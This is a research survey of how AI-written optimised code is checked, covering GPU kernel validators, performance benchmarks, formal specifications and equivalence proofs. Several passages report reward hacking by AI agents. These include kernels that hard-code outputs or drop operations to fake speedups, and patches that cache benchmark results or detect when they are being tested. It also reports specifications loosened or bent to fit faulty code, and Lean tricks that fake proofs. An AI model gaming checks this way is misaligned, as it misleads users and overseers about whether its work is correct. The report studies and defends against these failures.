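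Comparing outputs can't reveal a breach of the library rule, because a kernel that calls the library returns the library's correct answer. KernelAudit instead replaces the result of a suspected library call with random noise and runs the kernel again. If the final output changes, it depended on that call. The timing rule is needed because a GPU works in the background, so a kernel can run some of its work where the timer doesn't wait for it to finish.

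Li and colleagues used this audit to judge six validators, the acceptance checks that other kernel-writing projects use. They collected 716 candidate kernels, of which the audit passed 172, failed 397 and left 147 undecided. Of the kernels that a validator accepted and the audit could decide, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the validator. The validators also rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the kernels that passed the audit.

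These rates do not apply to kernels in ordinary use. The pool includes 60 kernels built to break the library rule, and Li and colleagues imposed their own ban on libraries on the two largest collections, whose original prompts had none. The ban accounts for many of the failures, since the audit found forbidden library use in 313 candidates and wrong outputs in 118. The judgements of human reviewers who allowed openly declared library calls put the failure rate for accepted kernels from those two collections at 44.2% to 51.6%, compared with the audit's 56.1% to 70.8%.

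The library rule matters to someone who is replacing the library or measuring how well a model writes kernels. A user who only wants a fast program loses nothing if a correct kernel calls a good library. The timing obligation matters to anyone comparing speeds. KernelAudit found no violation of it among the 716 candidates, but this is weak evidence because it also missed hidden background work that Li and colleagues had planted as a test.

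### The disputed 39.5%

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited 2,638 kernels from a public collection. Each had a recorded speedup, which they took to mean that the original system's checks had accepted it. They found that 39.5% of the kernels were broken in ways that would count as failures under any tolerance.

Most of this figure comes from one kind of fault. When a calculation has no meaningful answer, such as 0 divided by 0, computers return NaN ("not a number"). If the input contains a NaN or an infinity, PyTorch normally passes it on, which warns the user that something has gone wrong. Of the 1,043 faulty kernels, 868 returned an ordinary number somewhere that PyTorch would have returned a NaN or an infinity. Without the test for this fault, the rate is 8.7%.

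Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel should be a drop-in replacement for a particular piece of PyTorch, so changing how it handles NaN changes the operation. This is the conservative reading, under which an optimiser must preserve behaviour the specification doesn't mention. On the permissive reading, an optimiser may change NaN handling because nobody asked for it to be preserved, and 8.7% is the fairer figure. A team training a large model has good reason to prefer the conservative reading, because a kernel that fails to pass on a NaN lets the training continue on corrupted numbers.

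The 8.7% includes faults that few people would defend. One matrix multiplication kernel, with a recorded speedup of 4.04x, returned every result in the same piece of memory, so each call overwrote the previous result. A program that multiplied two pairs of matrices and then compared the products would have compared the second product with itself. According to Shah and Shrestha, the speedup came from this reuse of memory.

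They also checked by hand 31 kernels that had passed KernelBench's standard check but failed their own. Sixteen were plainly broken, eight were faulty only under a strict tolerance, and seven fell outside the audit's scope.

### Contracts and the Sakana case

One response to such disputes is to write down what a kernel must do. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes a format with eight parts: an identifier, the operations covered, the conditions on inputs, the required relation between output and reference, the tolerance, the reference, the procedure for measuring compliance, and the pattern that reveals a violation. Veit gives the example of a kernel described as supporting "FP8", an 8-bit number format. The description doesn't specify how precisely the kernel keeps its running totals, so two kernels can both fit it and give noticeably different results.

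A contract in this format must also come with two sample programs, one that satisfies the contract and one that passes basic tests but violates it. If the measuring procedure doesn't distinguish them, it is too weak. Any team could apply this safeguard to an ordinary test suite with little effort. For ReLU, the bad sample could be a function that returns its input, which KernelBench's original tests would have accepted.

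Veit applies the format to the AI CUDA Engineer, a kernel-writing system that Sakana AI released in 2025. Sakana later examined cheating kernels in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). According to Veit's summary of the findings, some kernels reached false speedups of 50 to 120 times by leaving out operations, hard-coding outputs or relying on assumptions about a model's weights. Excluding the affected tasks lowered the average speedup over 200 tasks from 3.13 to 1.49.

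Veit attributes this to an under-specified contract rather than a failure of the model. The implied promise was that a kernel works for every shape it is said to handle, but the tests used only the benchmark's shapes. Veit's contract therefore requires tests on other shapes. Shah and Shrestha's results give this some support. They tested 213 of the system's kernels that it had marked correct and found that 43 had faults unrelated to numerical precision, 37 of which failed when the shape changed.

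Testing other shapes would still miss GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, and catching assumptions about weights requires tests with different weights. Veit's diagnosis is also partly a matter of definition. A contract in this format includes the measuring procedure, so any test that is too weak makes the contract under-specified. If the specification is instead just the ordinary meaning of the task, the check is at fault, as with the rate limiter. The engineer has to repair the test either way, but the system that wrote the kernel is excused only under Veit's definition. Veit accepts that better contracts won't eliminate reward hacking.

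### Speeding up whole repositories

Agents that optimise existing projects face different tests, because these projects usually have their own test suites. The GSO benchmark has 102 tasks from ten projects. The agent receives a slow script and must change the project's code to make the script run faster. Hidden tests then check correctness and measure speed on other uses of the function the script calls. The agent succeeds if its patch passes and achieves at least 95% of the speedup of a human expert's patch.

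SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks and times only the script that the agent has already seen. It checks correctness with a selection of the project's existing tests. The score for a task is the agent's speedup divided by the expert's, except that a patch that fails the tests scores 1 divided by the expert's speedup. An agent that changed nothing would get the same score, so it loses no points by trying a risky patch instead, even though a broken program is far worse than a slow one in real use.

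The overall SWE-fficiency score is a harmonic mean, which gives heavy weight to low scores. If an agent scores 1 on 99 tasks and 0.01 on one where the expert made the code 100 times faster, its overall score is about 0.5. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that a submission's ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. The agent therefore has most reason to take risks on tasks where the expert's speedup was largest.

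An agent can also exploit the way a benchmark measures time. In one of *PerfAgent*'s experiments, an agent that received only timings appeared to match the expert on 62% of a 100-task version of SWE-fficiency. A hack detector rejected 18 of its successful patches, which left 44%. Fourteen of the 18 involved caching or other stored state. The script ran the same workload many times, so a patch could do the work once, save the result and return it on every later run. When the researchers timed only the first run, the number of hacks fell to three.

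Timing only the first run also gives no credit for a legitimate cache, which helps users who often repeat a request. It would be fairer to time a realistic mix of new and repeated requests, but someone would have to find out what that mix is. Other patches inspected which functions were running to detect whether the benchmark was timing or testing them, and ran different code in each case. SWE-fficiency's detector checks for this trick but missed the caches.

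*PerfAgent* also compared kinds of feedback. In the results below, a patch counts as a success if it was correct, roughly matched the expert's speed and passed the hack detector. All figures are percentages of tasks for GPT-5.1.

| Feedback to the agent | GSO: correct | GSO: success | SWE-fficiency-Lite: correct | SWE-fficiency-Lite: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timings | 91.2 | 29.4 | 80 | 46 |
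| Timings and tests | 96.1 | 20.6 | 93 | 46 |
| Timings and profile | 95.1 | 34.4 | 83 | 57 |
| All three | 96.1 | 39.2 | 90 | 74 |

On GSO, adding test results made the patches correct more often but fast less often, probably in part because the agent settled for safer changes. Also adding a profile more than reversed the drop in fast patches. Before the hack detector removed any patches, the full system scored 44.1% on GSO and 75% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. The detector had a larger effect on a weaker open model, Kimi-K2, whose GSO score with a standard agent program fell from 9.8% to 3.9%.

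Comparing outputs exactly works poorly for some projects. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses 54 tasks from vLLM and SGLang, two systems that run large language models for many users at once. Small rounding differences in these systems can change the wording of a model's answer without making it worse. So if a patch matches or beats the expert's speed, the benchmark compares the model's accuracy on standard question sets with and without the patch. This checks what most users care about, but because it compares averages, a patch that spoiled ten correct answers and fixed ten wrong ones would pass.

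Nangia and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each patch addressed the bottleneck named in the task. Claude Code matched or beat the expert's speed on seven of the 15 SGLang tasks, but three of those patches changed unrelated code. Users might still welcome the speedup, but somebody then has to review changes to code the agent wasn't asked to touch.

Even an honest timing can mislead. Chen and colleagues re-ran the human experts' patches for 740 tasks on four types of cloud machine, three times on each. They counted how many were faster than the original code every time, and how many met the benchmark's own standard every time:

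| Benchmark | Tasks | Always faster | Always met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

The experts' patches in SWE-Perf hardly change the running time, with a median reduction of 0.03%. If the differences between candidates are smaller than the random variation in timing, keeping the fastest one amounts to choosing by chance. Each edit kept this way still risks changing the program's behaviour without making it faster.

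### The price of a stricter check

Tightening an acceptance check stops some bad optimisations and also rejects some good ones. It is worthwhile if

extra bad programs rejected × harm from each > extra good programs rejected × benefit of each

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) compared 24 kernels with a high-precision reference on varied inputs. The check caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Shah and Shrestha describe a larger companion study, which set the tolerance for each operation from the errors measured in correct kernels. This raised the number of faulty kernels caught from 1,805 to 2,034 out of 2,467, but it also raised the number of correct kernels rejected from none to 20 out of 1,882. With a similar mix of faulty and correct kernels, the stricter tolerance is better unless a good optimisation does more than eleven times as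 much good as a bad one does harm.

A much stricter gate delivers fewer unsafe kernels, but it also delivers kernels for fewer tasks. Li and colleagues gave each validator the same five candidate kernels for each of 232 tasks, and the validator could deliver one that it accepted or none. The six existing validators delivered a kernel for between 40.1% and 90.5% of the tasks, but human reviewers judged between 15.1% and 40.5% of the delivered kernels unsafe. A gate based on KernelAudit delivered a kernel for only 26.7% of the tasks, and one or two of those 62 kernels were unsafe.

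Most of the lost deliveries reflect missing evidence rather than proven faults. Of the 1,160 candidates, 187 failed the audit and 789 had inconclusive results. Better tools for resolving the inconclusive cases could therefore recover many good kernels without letting more bad ones through. The gate also lost little confirmed speed. It delivered a kernel that passed the audit and had a credible speedup for six tasks. The existing validators, choosing their fastest candidates, did so for three to five. These numbers are very small, and the audit itself determined which kernels counted.

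Some strict requirements slow down even the best program that satisfies them. Veit cites a measurement of FlashAttention-3, a widely used kernel for language models, in which requiring identical results on every run cut the speed of one training step by up to 37.9%. A bank auditing a model's decisions might accept that slowdown, but a company serving a chatbot probably wouldn't.

Some specialisations can stay fast and still pass a strict check if the program tests its assumption at run time and uses the general method when the assumption fails. Jitskit's array could compare the stored key with the requested one and use an ordinary index when they differ. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel checked the shape of its input in this way, which takes a single quick comparison. It didn't check for negative numbers, because reading every number would have used up much of the time it saved.

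## Formal specifications and their errors

A proof requirement would have stopped GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returns its input unchanged, even if nobody had thought of negative numbers. The formal specification, a statement written in logic, is one line requiring each output to equal the larger of the input and zero. Nobody can prove that this kernel meets the specification, because it fails for negative inputs. However, somebody still has to write the specification correctly.

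Take a function that receives a list a of 32-bit whole numbers and returns the largest, r. Its specification has a precondition and two postconditions:

- precondition: a is not empty
- first postcondition: r ≥ x for every x in a
- second postcondition: r is in a

Write P(a) for the precondition, Q(a, r) for the two postconditions together, and f for the program. A proof then establishes that

for every list a, if P(a) holds, then Q(a, f(a)) holds

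The proof covers every non-empty list. Only one number satisfies both postconditions for a given list, so the program can't return a wrong result. For an empty list, the program may return any number, such as 7, or crash. The proof also covers only the stated property, so a program that takes an hour to find the largest of three numbers still satisfies it.

### Testing a specification

Suppose the author forgets the second postcondition. Proofs still go through, but for more programs than the author wanted. Trying the specification on one correct program and three deliberately broken ones reveals the mistake:

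| Program | Result for 3, 5, 8 | Result for −4, −2 | First postcondition only | Both postconditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | −2 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Starts its running maximum at 0 | 8 | 0 | Accepts | Reject |
| Always returns 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 | Accepts | Reject |
| Skips the last number | 5 | −4 | Rejects | Reject |

The third program returns the largest 32-bit number, which is at least as large as anything in the list. An optimiser given only the first postcondition would choose this program because the program never reads the list.

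A specification can also be too strong. If the first postcondition required r to be greater than the number at every other position, it would reject the correct program on the list 8, 3, 8. A good specification must therefore accept correct results and reject wrong ones. Lahiri, in *Intent Formalization*, calls these properties soundness and completeness, but other researchers swap the two terms. A team can measure both on pairs of inputs and results before anybody writes the program, but the score depends on which wrong results the team tries. If they all came from the program that skips the last number, the weak specification would get a perfect score.

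Preconditions need their own tests. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepted every correct result and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition excluded all the inputs that the program had to handle. Every program satisfies such a specification, because no permitted input could make it fail. They built the example to show an error that existing measures miss, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

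*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the possible errors with binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. The function should return the first position of the number, or −1 if it is missing.

| Error | In the example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too narrow | Each number must be larger than the one before | The program may do anything with a list that contains a number twice |
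| Precondition too wide | The list need not be sorted | Nobody can prove a correct binary search, because it relies on the order |
| Postcondition too narrow | The result may not be −1 | Nobody can prove a program that correctly reports a missing number |
| Postcondition too wide | Any position holding the number will do | The program may return a later position |

The first and last errors make the specification accept bad programs, while the other two make it reject good ones. The second also leads to slower code, because a search through the whole list would still meet the specification.

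Agarwal and colleagues had AI agents write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. They turned each specification into a program that could check concrete examples, including inputs that contestants had devised to make one another's solutions fail. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right, and the other leading models got 51.1% to 57.8%. Models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could write correct code for.

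Reading a specification is a weaker check than testing it. Language model judges missed 26% of the failures that these tests caught. Human experts also miss errors. Lahiri describes GPT-4's specification for a function that returns the elements common to two lists. It required every returned element to occur in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it, just as it satisfied the shop's first sorting specification.

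### Specifications that state nothing

Many tools that write specifications with AI start from an existing program and count a specification as successful when a verifier proves that the program satisfies it. A specification that requires nothing therefore always succeeds. *Path2Spec* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) re-ran SpecGen, a leading tool of this kind, on two collections of Java programs. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 25% to 33% of the verified specifications had no postcondition or only "true" as one, compared with 13% to 19% with DeepSeek-R1. Another specification had the postcondition that the result lies between the smallest and largest possible integers, which is true of any integer.

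Huang and colleagues also compared SpecGen's output with specifications that people had written. If P and Q are the human precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ are the generated ones, the generated pair is at least as good when

P implies P′, and Q′ implies Q

so that it covers at least the same inputs and restricts the results at least as tightly. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 107 generated pairs passed verification. Of these, 41 met the standard, 37 were clearly weaker, and for the other 29 the comparison was mixed or undecided. GPT-5 did better, with 78 of 135 verified pairs meeting the standard and 21 clearly weaker.

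Huang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how these tools work. When the verifier rejects a specification of a complex program, the model tends to drop or loosen conditions until the verifier accepts it. The tool is then optimising specifications to pass verification, and an empty specification passes.

The tool Path2Spec first lists the paths that execution can take through a program, then writes a separate precondition and postcondition for each. With GPT-5, this raised the number of pairs that met the human standard from 78 to 114. But the tool takes those conditions from the code, so if the program is wrong, the specification will be wrong too, however precisely it describes what the program does.

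### Specifications bent to fit faulty code

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when the code may be wrong. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 of them correct and 903 incorrect. Three models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro) received the contest's description of the problem together with one program, without being told whether it was correct, and wrote a specification. For an incorrect program, a faithful specification should make verification fail. The three models' results on the incorrect programs add up as follows:

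| Outcome | Specifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 979 | 36% |
| Verification failed, specification faithful | 676 | 25% |
| Verification failed, specification wrong | 368 | 14% |
| Verification failed, specification hard to classify | 501 | 18% |
| Verification passed, specification bent to fit the code | 111 | 4% |
| Verification passed, specification too weak | 74 | 3% |

The last two rows are the dangerous ones, because a user would see a proof of a faulty program. The models obtained a proof in only 6.8% of attempts on incorrect programs, but they also did so in only 18.5% of attempts on correct ones. If half of all programs were faulty, about 27% of the "verified" ones would be faulty, or about 13% for GPT-5.5 alone.

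The split between bent and weak specifications is less certain than the total. Wang and colleagues labelled the specifications automatically, by running each one as a check on up to 40 test cases, and the labels agreed only moderately with human judgement. They also ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which probably hurt the models' results.

One of the correct programs shows how copying the code makes a postcondition easier to prove. The program computes the number of cells in a diamond that starts as a single cell and gains a ring at each step. It returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a postcondition with the same formula, which the verifier proved at once. When it was also given the description, it defined the diamond ring by ring, and the verifier could not prove that the formula matched this definition. Yet only the ring-by-ring version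 would have caught a wrong formula, because a copied postcondition passes whatever formula the program contains. Over all the correct programs, hiding the description raised the number of proofs from 277 to 341.

Asking a model to repair its specification doesn't reliably help. Wang and colleagues had the model work out the expected conditions from the description alone, then showed it the code, and then had it revise its specification using feedback from the verifier and an AI judge. This process raised the number of faithful specifications for incorrect programs from 676 to 799. But GPT-5.5 did best after the first revision and then got worse, possibly because further revisions made the specification match the faulty code more closely.

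In this study, a proof was weaker evidence that a program was correct than careful informal reasoning was. In the HoarePrompt method, a model describes the program's state in ordinary language at each step and then gives a verdict. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of incorrect ones. Formal verification with the same model accepted only 25.2% of correct programs and about 3.7% of incorrect ones.

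### Looking for permissive specifications

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, looked directly for specifications that allow too much. Six models wrote specifications for 164 short Python problems. To pass, a specification had to accept every correct example for its problem, about 756 on average. The researchers then tested it against ten wrong results, most of which came from small deliberate changes to the correct program, such as replacing "<" with "≥". The specification failed if a model could prove that it accepted any of these wrong results.

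The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 problems, or 28%. None of the recorded failures came from a specification that was too permissive. For all six models, every specification that accepted all the correct examples also passed the checks on the incorrect ones. The main obstacles were invalid syntax and the difficulty of proving that a specification accepts a given example. When the researchers put their own carefully reviewed specifications through the same proof process, only 50 of the 164 passed on every correct example. The 28% therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than how well models understand a problem.

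This is hard to reconcile with the empty specifications from SpecGen, which would easily have accepted all the correct examples. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' models wrote each specification once and it did not have to pass a verifier, so there was no benefit in weakening it. The studies also used different models, problems and languages, and Yang and colleagues suggest that short problems leave little room for a specification to be too loose. Weak conditions do still appear when there is no verifier to pass. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote conditions to check partway through a program, and scored 0.63 for holding on correct runs but only 0.26 for also rejecting faulty ones. A typical weak condition is that a list's length is at least zero.

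### When one agent writes both

If the same agent writes the program and the specification, its task changes from the one at the start of this report to

minimise cost(p) over all pairs (p, S) with p in A(S)

The easiest solution is a program that does nothing, paired with a specification that requires nothing. A proof checker accepts this pair because it checks only that the program satisfies the specification. The postcondition "true" is the formal counterpart of the "assert True" that Sonnet substituted for a test.

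An agent that isn't trying to cheat can produce the same kind of empty agreement by misunderstanding the request. Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a function to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. An agent that picks the first meaning will write it into both the code and the specification, and the proof will succeed even if the user meant the second.

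This danger is smaller if the agent can't change the specification after seeing the code, and if the specification must reject a set of broken programs before anybody relies on it. A second agent can write the specification, but it may share the first one's assumptions, as the six builds of the rate limiter did. In optimisation, a team can also avoid the problem by using the old program as the specification.

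### Do adequate specifications exist?

All of this assumes that a right specification exists. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, doubts this for most software. Its *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels have natural formal specifications, and that verifying them is expensive but possible. It argues that web browsers and word processors lack such specifications because nobody can state precisely and coherently what they should do.

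The main example is PDF, which has a maintained standard and many implementations. Users blame the PDF reader when a document fails to open, so every reader tries to repair faulty documents, each a little differently. Galois could not classify most documents in a large collection as good or bad. It worked for several years with the association that maintains the standard, but its formal specification still neither matched real PDF readers nor settled what they should do. Similarly, when Galois tells a client that a system departs from its documents, the client may reply that this doesn't matter, or that the team changed the behaviour six months ago.

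The PDF case is good evidence against a complete specification of what every PDF reader should do, but weaker evidence against specifying limits for an optimiser, which usually works on one reader whose current behaviour is definite. Galois also accepts that a partial specification can be simple and useful, and cites the guarantee that programs in the safe part of Rust have no memory errors. A browser can meet that guarantee even if nobody has specified everything a browser should do.

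The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez makes a different objection in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). OpenAI published a prose specification for Symphony, a program that manages coding agents, and invited readers to have an agent build it in any language. Gonzalez points out that much of the document is code in disguise. For example, it sets the waiting time before a retry, in milliseconds, as

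min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum)

With the default maximum of five minutes, the waits are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and then 300 seconds each time. "Wait longer after each failure" would be easier to read but would let the agent choose all those numbers.

The Symphony specification is about a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation, but it wasn't enough for Claude Code to produce a working version. Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell and had to ask it to fix several bugs. The result then made no progress on a sample task, creating an empty repository. One attempt in one language can't show how often this happens, but Gonzalez adds that most implementations of YAML, a widely used data format, don't fully conform to its specification either, although that specification is very detailed and has its own tests. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-generated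 code, argues that full formal specifications for messy real applications are often longer and harder to write than the programs themselves.

Gonzalez's argument is strongest for programs like Symphony, which consist largely of arbitrary decisions. It is weaker for a program that finds the largest number in a list, because the two postconditions stay the same however elaborate the program becomes. Optimisation often makes a program longer and more complicated without changing what it must return, so the specification becomes shorter and simpler relative to the program. Even a specification that is itself code can help an optimiser if it is short, slow and easy to check.

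### Degrees of precision

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, agrees that users rarely have a complete specification in mind, but concludes that they should specify as much as the job warrants. Writing a few tests to settle likely misunderstandings takes the least effort. Users can go further with conditions that the program checks as it runs, then logical specifications for proof, and finally specifications in specialised languages that are complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from them. Lahiri calls translating a user's wishes into any of these forms "intent formalization".

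Lahiri accepts that only the user can say whether a specification is right, so the aim is to ask the user the fewest, most useful questions. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they give different results. If the user asks for the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder may ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps repeats. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it.

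TiCoder asks these questions only where its candidates disagree. All six builds of the rate limiter allowed a request with a cost of zero, so TiCoder would not have asked about that case if they had been its candidates. Lahiri's most complete example is 3DGen, a system that turned written standards into formal specifications for 20 network formats and generated verified parsers from them. This does little to answer Galois, which lists parsers among the software that is easy to specify. The stronger reply is that partial specifications already help. Postconditions written by language models caught about one in eight of the real bugs in a benchmark of large Java projects.

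### Proving the whole system together

In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala answers the narrower worry that a mistake in one of a large system's many internal specifications could invalidate a proof that relies on it. These specifications include the definitions of the system's programming language and its processor's instructions, and they can be far longer than the specification of the program itself.

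Suppose a program reads the 101st element of a 100-element list. The program's proof assumes that this returns a safe default value, while the compiler's proof treats it as undefined behaviour. Each proof is valid alone, but the compiler may delete a safety check that the program needs. If engineers instead prove the program, the compiler and the hardware as one system, the two proofs have to use the same definition of the language. The compiler's proof fails if that definition guarantees too much, and the program's proof fails if it guarantees too little. If the whole proof succeeds, any remaining mistakes in the internal specifications can't affect the final theorem. People then need to trust only the top specification, which states what the system must do, and the bottom one, where the proof stops.

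Chlipala's group has done this for two small systems with clear purposes: a lightbulb controlled over the internet, down to the digital hardware, and the software of a garage-door opener that only the holder of a secret key can operate.

The argument suggests where an AI optimiser may safely write its own specifications. Suppose an agent splits a program into parts and gives the function that finds the largest number the postcondition "true". If the rest of the program relies on getting the largest number, its proof will fail, and the agent will have to strengthen the postcondition. The agent could therefore rewrite internal functions and their specifications freely, as long as it can't change the top-level specification. Chlipala notes that flaws may remain "in other dimensions", meaning in properties that the final theorem doesn't track. The approach also can't supply the top-level specification,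 which Galois thinks most systems lack.

Chlipala applies the same reasoning to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He compares a faulty specification to a badly worded wish that a genie grants literally, and asks at what level an alignment specification should be written. Most proposals put human values at the top. Chlipala sees no obvious reason to favour that level, since life can be described in many layers and people's views of who deserves moral concern have widened over time. His engineering objection is that human values resemble an old, complicated program that nobody designed to be understood, and that a proof about a specification with N separate concerns may have to deal with about N² interactions between them. He would prefer a simpler top-level goal, with any model of human beings inside the system, where mistakes in the model could not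 affect the final theorem. He concedes that people may not be clever enough to find such a goal.

For the shop's list of orders, the higher-level rule "whoever asks first gets the last lamp" is simpler than a full specification of sorting, and proving it would require the sort to keep tied orders in their original sequence. But this works only because the rule includes the customers' interest. If an alignment specification doesn't mention people, a proof protects their welfare only where it follows from the stated goal.

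## Proving equivalence to the existing program

An existing program settles many questions that its written specification leaves open. The shop's old sorting function puts A's order before B's, whether or not anybody recorded that this matters. A team that can't write an adequate specification can therefore keep the old function f as its reference implementation, and accept a faster function f′ only with a machine-checked proof that

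f(x) = f′(x) for every permitted input x

If f′ always returns the same results as f, it satisfies every functional specification that f satisfies, including those nobody has written down. A proof of equivalence therefore doesn't require anyone to state what f is for.

The difficulty is then in proving equivalence, because no procedure can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. An automatic check that never accepts a wrong rewrite must therefore reject some correct ones. Compiler researchers have dealt with this problem since the 1990s.

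### Checking a compiler's output

An optimising compiler replaces one program with another every time it runs. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) describes two ways to guarantee that the replacement is faithful. One is to prove, once, that the compiler preserves the behaviour of every program it compiles. The other, called translation validation, leaves the compiler unproved and uses a separate program, a validator, to compare each output with its source. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a validator built for the GNU C compiler. It compared the program before and after each optimisation pass, using a few heuristics and no help from the compiler.

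Leroy's CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Proving a validator correct can take less work than proving a compiler correct, if the validator is smaller and simpler. Once somebody has proved that the validator never approves a wrong output, the optimiser needs no proof. If the validator can't confirm an optimisation, the compiler can keep the unoptimised code, so users lose some speed but no correctness.

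The strictest meaning of "faithful" is that the source program and the compiled one have exactly the same possible behaviours. Leroy considers this too strict for C, which leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression. This definition would also forbid a compiler from deleting a division whose result is never used, because the division might have been by zero. CompCert's theorem therefore covers only "safe" source programs, those that never run into undefined behaviour, and guarantees that the compiled code does only what the source program could have done. The Linux code that read through a null pointer was not safe, so a theorem of this kind would not have stopped a compiler from deleting its null check.

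Testing supports the value of the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer's account of attacking verified software, cites a 2011 study in which random tests found no bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation passes but did find some in its front end, which nobody had yet proved.

### CryptOpt

A proved validator can also check the results of a random search. *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) used one for the arithmetic on very large numbers that secure web connections need. A tool called Fiat Cryptography already generated low-level code for this arithmetic, with a proof of correctness, and all the major web browsers had adopted it. But ordinary compilers turned such code into machine instructions that ran more slowly than those experts wrote by hand.

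CryptOpt starts from a randomly chosen sequence of instructions that does the calculation. It makes a random change, either moving an operation or replacing an instruction with another that does the same job. It times both versions on the actual processor and keeps the new one unless it is slower. The search tries 200,000 changes in total, with 1,000 on each of twenty different starting programs and the remaining 180,000 on the fastest of them.

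At the end, a checker compares the winning program with the code from Fiat Cryptography. It runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers and rewrites the resulting expressions into a standard form. If the old program computes (a + b) + c and the new one computes (b + c) + a, both become a + b + c. The checker accepts the new program if every output has the same expression in both.

Kuepper and colleagues proved the checker itself correct in Coq, a proof system similar to Lean. Their theorem covers the new program's outputs and also establishes that the program restores the registers its caller needs and that "all other memory is untouched", a frame condition. Nobody has to trust the search, because a fault in it could at worst produce a program that the checker rejects.

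Across ten types of processor, the resulting code was on average 1.74 times as fast as code compiled with GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code compiled with Clang. Checking one program took between a fraction of a second and about five minutes. In a separate test, CryptOpt beat the hand-written code in Bitcoin's cryptographic library by 4% on average. That code had no proof, because Fiat Cryptography had no matching program to compare it with.

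These programs are unusually easy to check because they contain no loops or branches, and the checker rejects any program with a jump. Kuepper and colleagues also designed the search and the checker together, so that the search makes only changes that the checker can recognise. CryptOpt can therefore reorder a calculation but can't discover a new algorithm.

### Letting an agent write the proof

An AI agent can propose a new algorithm, but automatic checkers often can't follow it. Ye and colleagues cite a system in which a language model rewrote loops, where the checker Alive2 could confirm only 38.2% of the test programs. Their own approach, which they call agentic verified optimisation, is to have the agent write the proof as well. The task is to

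minimise t(f′) over all pairs (f′, π) in which π proves that f = f′

where t(f′) is the running time on a chosen workload. Unlike an agent that also writes the specification, this one chooses only the program and the proof, and f stays fixed.

Keeping f fixed takes some care, because Lean has features that let an author get around an honest proof. Ye and colleagues' acceptance check already requires every existing definition to remain byte-for-byte identical. It also blocks these shortcuts:

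- Lean accepts a placeholder in place of a proof, and lets authors declare new axioms. The check allows only three standard axioms.
- An author can attach different compiled code to a definition, and so prove one function while running another. The check forbids this.
- An author can redefine what "equal" means for a type of data. The check rejects such definitions.
- One kind of proof step runs compiled code and trusts the answer. The check requires the kernel to verify every step instead.

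Irving (2025), in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, shows why the last rule matters. In 64-bit arithmetic without negative numbers, 0 − 1 wraps round to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. Lean's kernel proved this, but a compiler bug produced code that returned 1, so a proof step that trusted the compiled code proved that 0 − 1 equals 1. The two theorems contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including that any two programs are equivalent.

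### From 2ⁿ branches to n² steps

One of Ye and colleagues' examples shows what such a proof involves. The function takes a list of whole numbers and returns the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest selection, in the original order, in which each number is larger than the one before. For the list 4, 1, 3, 5, that subsequence is 1, 3, 5, so the function returns 3.

The reference implementation considers each number in turn and tries both taking it and skipping it. On a list that is already increasing, this makes 2ⁿ branches for n numbers, or more than a billion for a list of 30. The agent's version works from the end of the list and records the longest increasing subsequence that starts at each number:

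| Number | Longest subsequence starting there | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 2 |

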